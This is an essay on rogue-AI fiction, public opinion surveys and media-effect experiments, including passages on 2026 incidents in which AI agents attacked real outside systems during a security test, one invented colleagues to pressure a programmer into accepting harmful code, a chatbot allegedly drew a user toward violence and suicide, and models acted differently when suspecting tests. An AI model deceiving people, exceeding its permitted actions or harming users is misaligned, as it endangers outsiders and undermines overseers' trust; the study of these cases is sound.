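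A Google spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The company also said it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can give a warning in one message and return to the story in the next. The full record of about two months of conversations would settle much of the factual dispute.

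The suit seeks damages for faulty design, negligence and wrongful death. No court appears to have ruled on those claims as of early December 2026. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes the suit as part of a wave of lawsuits alleging that chatbots inspired violent acts.

If the allegations are accurate, this case contains more tropes of recruitment fiction than any other real case. A captive mind asks for rescue and offers love, as Ava seems to do in *Ex Machina*, and it wants a body. It also turns its recruit against the person most likely to notice that something is wrong. In *Upgrade*, a non-disclosure agreement similarly cuts Grey off from his mother.

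An important difference is that a fictional machine has a plan, and the recruit's work advances it. Joel Gavalas's own complaint describes his son as an "armed operative in an imagined war". A chatbot writes each reply to fit the conversation so far, so once a conversation has become a thriller, the next reply is likely to continue the plot. Gemini may have had no goal that a robot body would serve. The danger to people at the airport that day would have been the same, but the case would be a poor match for the threat models, which start from an AI with a goal.

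Devotion to a chatbot more often leads people to post things online. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez describes a type of persona that began appearing in many people's chatbot conversations in spring 2025, mostly with GPT-4o. These personas talk about spirals, awakening and the rights of AI, and their users often come to see them as conscious partners. Some users publish the personas' manifestos or share "seeds", blocks of text meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez compares the persona to a parasite and the user to the host that spreads it.

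Here the human host helps the AI reproduce, as in *Demon Seed*, but is not forced to. Users can close the chat window, while Bane and Corto had no such way out. The comparison with a parasite has other weaknesses. Lopez worked largely from public posts, which would rarely include people who met such a persona and lost interest. A parasite harms its host by definition, but some users value the company. It is also hard to tell whether the chatbot is influencing the user or the reverse, because a person who brings mystical ideas to a chatbot will tend to get mystical ideas back.

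That last objection is weaker when people who don't know each other report the same odd vocabulary, because the model is probably contributing something, at least until the phrases are all over the internet and anyone can copy them. But a persona can spread without intending to. Chain letters lasted for decades because readers copied the ones that included instructions to do so. Lopez's observations could all be correct even if none of these personas has a purpose, though the word "parasitic" may lead readers to assume one.

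### The word "rogue"

News coverage of the AISI incident soon adopted the language of films. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* used "rogue" in its headline, while AISI itself wrote of "unsanctioned" actions. The programmer Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no hacking filters had attacked real targets. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* similarly points out that security tests of this kind usually provide a path for an attack.

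Those are fair points about whom to blame, but an AI can go rogue in a predictable way. AISI was responsible for the agent and plainly did not want it to deceive a volunteer programmer. The October experiments strengthen the case for the word "rogue", since Mythos 5 kept attacking after getting good evidence that the target was a real outsider. "Loss of control", in the strict sense of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, would be far too strong for a test that staff ended within an hour of the alarm.

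Most of what happens on RentAHuman isn't rogue behavior. An agent that hires somebody to deliver a soft drink because its owner told it to is following instructions. GPT-4 was also doing roughly what its testers had asked. The coding tool would count as rogue if it hired people without the programmer's knowledge, but it's unclear whether it did.

Whether Gemini is called rogue affects who is held responsible for a death. If the alleged conversations took place, the chatbot acted against the purpose Google states for it, which would make it rogue in the same sense. But Joel Gavalas's lawsuit alleges a faulty product, which puts the responsibility on the company that built and sold it. Hermann's warning that talk of a manipulative machine can excuse its owners applies more directly here than it does to *Ex Machina*.

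### How often, and with what intent

AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places the 17 in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long attempt on one project, and every run used the same unusual set-up, the rate of nine in 43 applies to little beyond that week's test.

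To test whether the behaviour was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which an agent that was stuck could target an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Four other models did so in 1% or fewer. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one model, but its frequency varies too much between models for a single figure to describe AI in general. The rates also apply only to situations that offer the opportunity, since the researchers wrote every scenario to include it.

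The low figures are hard to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may behave better, or they may just be more likely to recognize a test. GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently when it believes the people are real.

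Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a larger search. Staff searched about 481 million records of the company's models' activity, mainly from testing and training, and found four incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems, and nothing else as serious. That ratio can make such incidents look rarer than they are, because the company deliberately searched a broad set of records, and many of them presumably come from work in which the model had no way to reach an outsider. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed one of the four because it left out a set of tests that turned out to have internet access. The larger search looked for signs of internet access and break-ins, so it might have missed an agent that talked someone into doing it a favour.

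Intent is at least as hard to establish as frequency. Investigators know about Mythos 5's reasons only from the reasoning it wrote down and the answers it gave, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify either. When it attacked, it often wrote nothing about possible harm to real people. The thought may never have arisen, or it may have had some influence without leaving a trace in the text. For RentAHuman, there is no record of reasoning, only a listing and the type of account behind it.

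The known cases are the ones that somebody noticed. AISI's staff saw odd traffic, a maintainer read the code before approving it, and a father went to court. A person who did a small paid job for an AI without ever learning who the employer was would have had nothing to report.

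## What surveys and interviews say about fiction and fear of AI

Very few people have dealt with a rogue AI, so most people's ideas about one come from other sources. Researchers in several countries have tried to find out how much comes from films and series. Their results suggest that many of the images people have of a bad future with AI come from fiction, but that fiction has much less influence on what they expect to happen.

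### Imagining and expecting

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. None was taking a science or technology degree or working in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. They interviewed 30 of the students between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad long-term future involving robots and AI, and a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student actually expected.

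They kept the questions separate because people can describe something vividly without believing in it, as most people can with vampires.

Students easily came up with bad futures. They described robot uprisings, machine dictatorships and a world where people had nothing useful left to do, and many named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the series *Black Mirror*. One answered "Like the Matrix!" when asked for a bad future, and about a third used a title as shorthand in this way, trusting the interviewer to fill in the rest.

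Students' ideas of a good future were much vaguer and not very different from the present. They hoped for better healthcare and education, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes. Only a few could name a hopeful example from fiction, such as *Star Wars* or *Her*. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures.

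The students expected a far milder future than the ones they had imagined. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated something real. One said the films have "a little bit of truth in them" but are "terribly amplified". The students thought the worst outcomes were unlikely and typically put them 100 to 200 years away. A few had come to think better of AI because the films seemed so one-sided.

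All but eight of the students said science fiction had influenced them, and seven of those eight had brought it up unprompted. The influence doesn't seem to depend on having seen the films. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." But mentioning a film is weak evidence of influence, because people can use a title as a label for a worry that came from somewhere else.

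The second group of students relied less on films than the first. Many had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. The two groups were different people, so we can't tell from the comparison whether anyone changed their mind, but daily use of real AI probably made some difference.

The imagination gap is clear enough among these 60 students, but its cause is less certain. One student suggested that bad futures have more potential for drama, which may be true of almost any subject. The same students might have found it easier to describe a terrible school than a perfect one. Vicsek and Pinter didn't ask about another technology for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of AI films from a general difficulty in describing good outcomes.

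The bad futures they report are mostly open war or open rule by machines, as in *The Terminator*, rather than anything like *Eagle Eye*. A student who pictures the danger this way might not see a threat in an AI that quietly paid somebody to run an errand. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like science fiction. They could easily dismiss concerns about recruitment by AI for this reason, since even an accurate account of the request for a robot body on RentAHuman sounds made up.

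### The stories experts miss

The 25 academics interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* in the summer of 2020 also thought there were too few good stories about AI, and one spoke of a "story crisis". They complained that hopeful stories were too optimistic or treated AI as magic, while frightening ones were about the end of humanity or a threat to the individual's job and safety. They blamed technology companies as well as film-makers, because companies also tell stories about what their products can do in order to sell them.

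They mainly wanted stories about ordinary uses. One pointed out that AI does much of its useful work in factories, farms and postal systems, where stories are seldom set. Another proposed testing a story about AI by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether it still makes sense. *Eagle Eye* mostly passes, though the change might lead the audience to ask who wrote the software.

Vicsek and Pinter want more than realism. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. This might well help people describe a good future in more detail, but people outside the group may not remember the result as well as they remember *The Terminator*.

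Several of the academics also assumed that the words "artificial intelligence" make the public think of the Terminator. A survey from the same year provides a way to check this assumption.

### What comes to mind first

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half (48%) gave a general answer about science or technology, most often "robots". Another 13% described something dangerous or out of control, 11% mentioned science fiction, 9% gave a specific use or product such as Alexa, and 9% mentioned a benefit to society. Thirty-five people, fewer than 2%, named the Terminator or Skynet, the computer behind it. Fifty-six, about 3%, said that AI would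 take over or end the world.

The academics were mostly wrong, at least about people's first thoughts. They may have been partly right about the imagery, because 554 people said "robots" and most AIs on screen are robots. But a one-word answer doesn't show whether the person was picturing a robot from a film, a robot in a car factory or a robot vacuum cleaner.

In the survey, 11% of respondents mentioned science fiction, whereas 50 of the 60 students in Budapest raised it without prompting. The form of the question probably explains much of the difference. The students spent half an hour or more discussing the distant future, including the worst one they could imagine, so they had many more chances to mention a film than people filling in one box on a survey. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that AI is a varied and shifting concept and that people's attitudes to it have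 many sides, so a single question is unlikely to capture them.

Films also come up in research on other subjects. In a focus group for *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a health study, one member recalled first seeing AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and thinking it was fantasy. *The Acceptability of AI-Driven Resource Signposting to Young People*, an interview study about a mental health app, quotes a participant who had mixed feelings about AI, probably because of a *Mission: Impossible* film. Its AI, the Entity, could help but could also do "a heck tonne of damage". The film is a recruitment story, since the Entity has people working for it, but the participant mentioned only the AI's power.

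### Whether viewers are more hostile to AI

If AI films made people hostile to AI, those who watch a lot of science fiction should become less supportive of it over time. Brewer and colleagues could test this because they surveyed 1,205 people twice, six months apart. They measured support on a scale from 0 to 4, using three questions about developing AI, publicly funding research and banning AI altogether. Average support rose slightly, from 2.57 to 2.66.

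People who watched more science fiction in March were no more or less supportive in the autumn than others who had started with similar views. The researchers also allowed for age, education, politics, overall television viewing and several other differences. People who followed technology news closely did become somewhat more supportive.

Watching science fiction predicted support only in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted support of 2.89 for frequent science fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it, but the two figures were almost the same among people who never followed such news. Among frequent viewers, predicted support was lower for those who often talked about technology (1.77) than for those who never did (2.65).

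Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was more often hopeful than alarming in 2020, led fans to take the friendly machines more seriously, and that the menacing ones were better topics of conversation. That is plausible, but the survey didn't record what respondents said or which films they had seen. The gaps are also between people at the extremes. Together, the combinations explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's later support.

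The survey treated all science fiction alike, whether its machines were friendly, like R2-D2, or hostile, like HAL. Friendly machines could have made viewers like AI more and hostile ones made them like it less, leaving no overall effect. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that science fiction in general turns people against AI, but it provides little evidence about rogue AI films in particular.

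*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 Americans conducted in spring 2020. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. The paper also compares people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically with those who didn't.

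Of those who found it realistic, 24% believed AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who found it unrealistic. The paper reports a statistically significant link, but a standard test on just these two groups gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Other differences were much larger. Leaving out people with no view either way, 42% of the first group thought they could feel affection for an AI, compared with 15% of the second. The first group was also less likely to think that AI could replace jobs or carry out surveillance.

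It isn't clear which belief came first. *Her* may persuade viewers that a person could love a computer, but people who already believe this will naturally find the film realistic. Respondents may also have used the word "realistic" loosely, since 42% applied it to the AI in the *Mass Effect* games, in which ancient starships enslave people's minds. *Black Mirror* had the highest figure, at 57%, and the *Terminator* films had 35%.

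All these figures are correlations, so people's opinions may have shaped their viewing. A third factor can also produce a link between the two. In Nader's survey, younger people, men and the better educated were more optimistic about AI, so if they also watched more science fiction, the films would seem to make people optimistic even if they had no effect. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured. Surveying the same people twice is better, because the viewing then comes before the change in opinion, but only a randomised experiment accounts for causes nobody measured.

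### Why frightening stories can go with support

Nader's respondents who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically were more optimistic about it. Among respondents who leaned one way or the other, 83% of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic about AI's future, compared with 64% of those who found them unrealistic. One might have expected the reverse, because films and games about AI are full of disasters.

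A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 found a similar pattern for technologies that don't exist yet. People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and of making other planets habitable. Support for mind uploading averaged 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the most frequent viewers scored nearly a point higher than the least frequent, after adjustment for age, politics, religion and other differences.

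The people who think mind uploading is safe can't all have got the idea from film and television. One episode of *Black Mirror* reunites two dead lovers in a pleasant simulation, but in others people imprison uploaded minds or repeatedly electrocute them.

One explanation is that a film has to show a technology working before it can show it going wrong. David Kirby, who studies science in film, argues that fictional inventions act as prototypes and can create excitement even when the story is a warning. His examples include *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film that helped raise interest in virtual reality. *Upgrade* could have the same effect, since the audience watches a paralysed man walk again well before it learns the chip's goal.

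Absorption in the story may also matter. In the 2024 survey, people who felt more immersed in science fiction were more in favour of transforming planets, and they thought both this and mind uploading more likely to arrive. But immersion didn't predict support for mind uploading, so it can't be the whole explanation. Enthusiasts for new technology may simply watch more science fiction, and the survey can't rule this out because it questioned people only once.

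People can also support a technology and fear it at the same time. Someone might want the government to fund AI research because they are afraid of what will happen if only companies do it. The three questions that Brewer and colleagues used would classify that person as a supporter without measuring their fear.

A frightening story can still turn people against a particular machine that looks like the one on screen. Nader and colleagues report that after the New York police acquired robot dogs in 2020, residents and City Council members compared them to the killer robot dogs in an episode of *Black Mirror*. The contract ended in April 2021. The comparison gave opponents a vivid way to object, though the police might have lost the argument without it.

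### Influence by people's own account

Brewer and Nader studied only Americans, and the films they asked about were mostly American. For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues asked the same questions of just over 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. The survey covered only AI in weapons, so its results may not apply to a chatbot or a computer that makes phone calls.

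Respondents chose which of four kinds of story had most influenced their thinking. In all four countries, the most common choice was the story in which AI gives its owners smarter weapons. The story in which AI overthrows its makers came second everywhere except Japan, where 34% said that none of the four had influenced them. Only 9% said this in India, where more than a quarter of respondents named films or other works themselves, such as the Tamil robot film *Enthiran*.

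Respondents also said whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulating such weapons. In India 57% said it had, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while 51% in Japan were unsure. When asked to explain, between 42% (in the United States) and 76% (in Japan) said they didn't know. People may be willing to say that films have influenced them without being able to say how, which makes their own accounts a poor measure of the effect. An AI also appears to have written some of the Indian answers.

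Many of the people who wrote about their worries were concerned about bad people using AI or about weapons malfunctioning. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator may have less influence than researchers tend to assume. One member of Nader's focus groups also described a worry closer to misuse than to a rogue AI, saying that AI would not cause a doomsday but that "someone would cause a doomsday scenario with AI".

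### The public's worries and the threat models

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked directly about loss of control. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI will do within ten years. The scores below are average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100, not percentages of people. A score above zero means the group leaned towards thinking the development likely or risky.

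| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 | +57 | +44 |
| considers humans a threat | −12 | −47 | +39 | +23 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | +42 | +31 |
| runs companies | −7 | −25 | +49 | +25 |
| controls what messages we receive | +52 | +65 | +56 | +65 |
| supervises our private life | +56 | +61 | +67 | +65 |
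| destroys many jobs | +46 | +57 | +49 | +46 |

The public thought loss of control more likely than not, while the experts thought it unlikely. But the public also thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity, as it might in a disaster film. The experts gave higher likelihoods than the public did for surveillance, job losses and control over the messages people receive.

Only about 25 experts scored each statement, so the scores are less precise than they look. The experts also answered before the AISI incident of July 2026, and some might now give a higher figure for loss of control.

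*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compares American opinion in 2024 and 2025. Views of the field did not improve, although more people had started using AI. The strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences. This is closer to researchers' threat models, such as the one in *AI 2027*, than to stories about a machine that hates people.

Otherwise, the public's worries and the threat models hardly overlap. Asked in 2020 what AI can do, 51% of Nader's respondents chose replacing human jobs and 44% chose surveillance, but only 19% chose taking over the world. An AI that replaces a company's staff or watches its customers is usually doing what it was bought to do. Threat models are attempts to explain how an AI that doesn't do what it was bought to do would get money, computers and helpers. Survey questions tend to cover the final disaster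 but not those steps.

None of the survey questions above is about whether an AI might pay, threaten or deceive somebody into acting for it. The German statements about running companies and controlling messages come closest, since an AI that ran a company could give its staff orders, and one that controlled people's messages could mislead many of them. But an AI can hire a courier without running a company. People who think AI will escape human control may be picturing an army of robots, a computer that nobody can switch off or a chatbot with thousands of willing helpers, and their answers would all be scored the same.

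Researchers could separate these pictures by asking about recruitment in plain terms. They could describe a small paid errand and ask people whether they would do it, whether they would want to know who was paying, and whether it would matter if the employer were an AI. It would be best to ask these questions before mentioning any films, because a respondent who has just been thinking about *The Terminator* may be more suspicious of the errand than usual.

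## Experiments on what stories do to audiences

Experimenters can separate the effect of a story from the tastes of its audience by choosing at random who sees it. A feature film takes two hours to watch, so most experiments on attitudes to AI have used much shorter material, such as a phrase, a picture or a few headlines.

### Reminders of films

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision, call these weapons "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using films to frighten people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether the films affect opinion in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority. They varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". Before asking about the weapons, they asked half the respondents which science fiction films and series they had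 seen. They asked the other half afterwards.

Neither the label nor the reminder of films made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just answered the questions about films. Pintér adds that viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to object than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

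Young and Carpenter conclude that the films strongly affect devoted fans but have no significant effect on the general population. This conclusion rests only partly on the experiment, because the researchers did not choose who watched the films. The timing of the reminder is better evidence because the researchers controlled it. But the most devoted fans are a small part of a sample of 1,000, and comparisons within small groups often show differences by chance.

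Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used pictures from the films themselves in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Their experiment was part of the March 2020 survey that Brewer and colleagues later followed up. After a short definition of AI, some people read a sentence saying it could improve lives and solve problems. Others read that it could disrupt lives and end humanity, and the rest read both sentences or neither. Each person also saw a smart speaker and the Siri logo, two household robots, a set of film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron), or no pictures.

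Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the fearful one and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap between the hopeful and fearful groups was statistically significant. The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they mattered slightly in combination with the text. Support ranged from 2.22 among people who read the fearful sentence and saw the film villains to 2.70 among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw the smart speaker and Siri logo.

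Chance could explain much of that gap of about half a point. The design produced 16 groups of about 120 people, and even if nothing had any effect, the highest and lowest groups would typically differ by about 0.3 points. Pintér takes the experiment as a sign that science fiction films could fundamentally affect public acceptance of AI. The evidence for that is weak, because the pictures had no clear effect without a matching sentence. A still of Ultron also leaves out everything it does in the film, including how it wins over the Maximoff twins.

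### Longer texts

One sentence may be too little to change anybody's mind. In May 2024, another team gave Americans mock news articles of just over 400 words. One group read about the benefits of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and another read a gloomy article on the same topics. A control group read only a definition. Everyone then used a 1-to-7 scale to rate AI's likely impact on those areas and on quality of life. The hopeful article raised the average rating by 0.40, and the gloomy one lowered it by 0.80.

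The gloomy article also reduced support for developing AI further and increased support for federal regulation, by 0.21 of a point. People's trust in science to solve problems fell by 0.22. These effects are larger than those of a single sentence, but the questions came straight after the article and covered the same topics. The researchers also dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. They couldn't apply that filter to people who had no article to read, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read.

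In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 815 Americans gave before and after reading about AI. Some questions were about losing control of AI, such as whether people might become unable to turn off an advanced system. Most participants read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, some of which described the software as thinking and making decisions, while others avoided such human terms. A separate group of 97 read extracts from published articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

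The articles about catastrophe substantially changed readers' views of AI, but describing AI in human terms had little or no effect. An account of what AI might do may therefore affect readers more than whether the writer makes it sound like a person. This may not apply to fiction, where the AI is usually a character. An article that says a chatbot "thinks" is very different from ARIIA's voice on the phone in *Eagle Eye*, and Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could have effects that one sitting doesn't.

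### Whether doomsday stories distract

Many critics say that frightening accounts of future AI draw attention away from the harm AI already does. In a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public risk assessment, quotes and disputes, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued along the same lines in *Scientific American*. Academics interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar complaint about stories of superintelligence, which they thought were easy to talk about because they were vivid.

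An experiment can test the charge if it means that frightened readers stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments, with 10,800 people in all, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

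In each experiment, one group saw five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups saw five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so they would read alike.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who saw the headlines about survival differed from those of the control group.

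| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Present harms are likely (1–10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1–10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

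The headlines about threats to human survival made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they slightly increased it. Even after reading these headlines, people still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 in May is what the critics would predict, and it only just missed statistical significance after the correction. But in June, when more people took part, the estimate was a rise of 0.11. Its p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of nearly 0.3 either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 on the ten-point scale is unlikely, at least for the Americans in that experiment.

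A more serious weakness is that participants can rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the dangers in February and May, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is suitably careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

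Critics may also mean that governments and funders get distracted, whether or not readers do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't rule this out. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can omit well-documented harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each link in that argument. One supposed link is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then crowds out work on present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rush to build more AI then made people worry about extinction. Critics would need to identify money or official time that would otherwise have gone to present harms, which a study of budgets might do but headline experiments can't.

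The two sides may also find it harder to keep their subjects separate than they did in 2024. In July 2026, an AI agent made up colleagues to pressure a volunteer programmer into accepting harmful code. The incident was both a present problem and a small example of what people who fear losing control of AI had predicted.

### From headlines to films

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes the social media post in which Hoes announced the results and called the existential threats "sci-fi doom". But the participants had read news-style headlines, and a film could affect people differently.

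A headline presents something as true, so a sceptical reader can question its source. People don't expect a thriller to have sources, and Green and Brock found that written stories could persuade people who knew they were fiction. A film might also have a stronger effect than five headlines because it lasts much longer and gives viewers characters to care about. But most such films end with the machine beaten, which may reassure people in a way that an unresolved newspaper warning doesn't.

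Experiments with actual stories are few and small, and the most careful one concerns a friendly robot. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. In *Robot and Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief gets the service robot that looks after him to help with burglaries, so the human recruits the machine. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

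Students who watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what care robots could do, scoring one point higher on a five-point scale. About two weeks later, the difference was still 0.97. But they were not noticeably more willing to use such a robot. Their average willingness was only 0.16 higher straight after the film and 0.12 higher two weeks later, and either difference could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the experiment could also have missed a real change of half a point.

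Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of care robots. Students with a clearer idea tended to feel that such robots fitted their own values, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three links (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79) gives an effect of 0.30. Random assignment supports only the first link, and the other two are correlations between questionnaire answers.

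If *Eagle Eye* works the same way, viewers could leave with a clear idea of how a computer might use them but no stronger belief that one will. The students in Budapest similarly pictured machine uprisings that they did not expect to happen.

Appel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Mara and Appel (2015), in which people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it did. Both experiments concern robots that people might have at home, and the researchers acknowledge that a film about a dangerous machine might have the opposite effect.

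In *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Brandt showed 102 American students about four and a half, ten or twelve minutes of the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", in which a trainer breaks the will of a digital copy of a woman's mind until it agrees to run her house. Students who saw the longest version felt more sympathy for the copy than those who saw only the opening. They were no more or less likely to think that humanity would be better off with such AI, or that it would ever exist. Every student saw at least the opening, so the experiment can't compare their views with those of people who saw none of the episode.

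Pintér describes a weaker study by Kumar and Rukmini (2024), in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about people and robots. Afterwards, nearly half thought a machine takeover was realistic. As Pintér points out, nobody knows what they thought beforehand, so the films may not have affected their views.

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have used a story in which an AI gets somebody to act for it through payment, threats or deception.

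### Testing a recruitment story

Such an experiment would be fairly cheap because a machine without a body can be portrayed mostly through its voice. Researchers could record four versions of a 40-minute audio drama and randomly assign 800 adults to each.

| Version | Plot | What a comparison with the "AI caller" version would test |
|---|---|---|
| AI caller | A rogue AI pays one stranger, threatens another and lies to a third to get a parcel into a laboratory | |
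| Human caller | A gang leader does the same by phone | Whether it matters that the caller is an AI |
| AI with drones | The rogue AI delivers the parcel with hijacked drones | Whether it matters that people do the work |
| No AI | An unrelated family drama | Whether the story has any effect |

The participants would review the drama without being told about any AI research. Two weeks later, they would answer what looked like a separate survey about several new technologies. For the main question, they would imagine that an AI had escaped its developer's control and needed something done in the physical world, then rate from 0 to 100 how likely it would be to get people to do it. The researchers would also ask how likely such an escape is in the next ten years, because a story could change people's ideas about how an escaped AI would act without making them expect an escape. The researchers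 would repeat both questions after three months, then explain the purpose of the study.

They would also need to decide in advance which changes are too small to matter, say those under five points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 and a quarter of the participants drop out, leaving 600 in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is 1.96 × 25 × √(2/600), or about 2.8 points.

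Suppose people who heard the family drama give an average answer of 40. If those who heard the story with the AI caller average 48, the estimated rise would be between about 5 and 11 points, so the story would have changed what people expect. If they average 41, the estimate would range from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 4, which would count against an effect because it would rule out a change of 5 points. If people who heard the version with a human caller also average 48, the story would have had an effect, but not because the caller was an AI.

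If the experiment found no effect, that result would apply only to hearing one drama once. Nearly all the participants would already know *The Terminator* or something like it, so the experiment would measure the effect of one more story rather than a lifetime of them. Cultivation, if it happens, would be too slow for the experiment to detect.

Questionnaires also can't show what people would do if an AI approached them. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose simulating future technologies and measuring people's behaviour as well as their attitudes, though they warn of serious threats to validity. In this case, after the final survey, an employer known only by an account name could offer every participant a small paid errand, such as ringing a library to confirm its opening hours. The researchers would record which participants accepted and which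 asked who was paying before deciding. People who had heard the AI caller might expect an AI to recruit people and still take the job without asking.

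## Experiments on what stories do to AI models

Stories about rogue AI may affect AI models as well as people, because developers train the models on text that includes such stories. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers use example conversations, ratings and rewards to turn the model into a helpful assistant.

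A model that can predict how a thriller continues might also continue one when placed in a similar scene. If people in the scene are about to switch off an AI, the familiar next step is for the AI to fight back. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the worry that text about malicious machines shapes how an AI agent expects AIs to behave, and that the agent then behaves that way. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher whose writing helped inspire experiments on this idea, calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

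### Tracing an answer back to HAL

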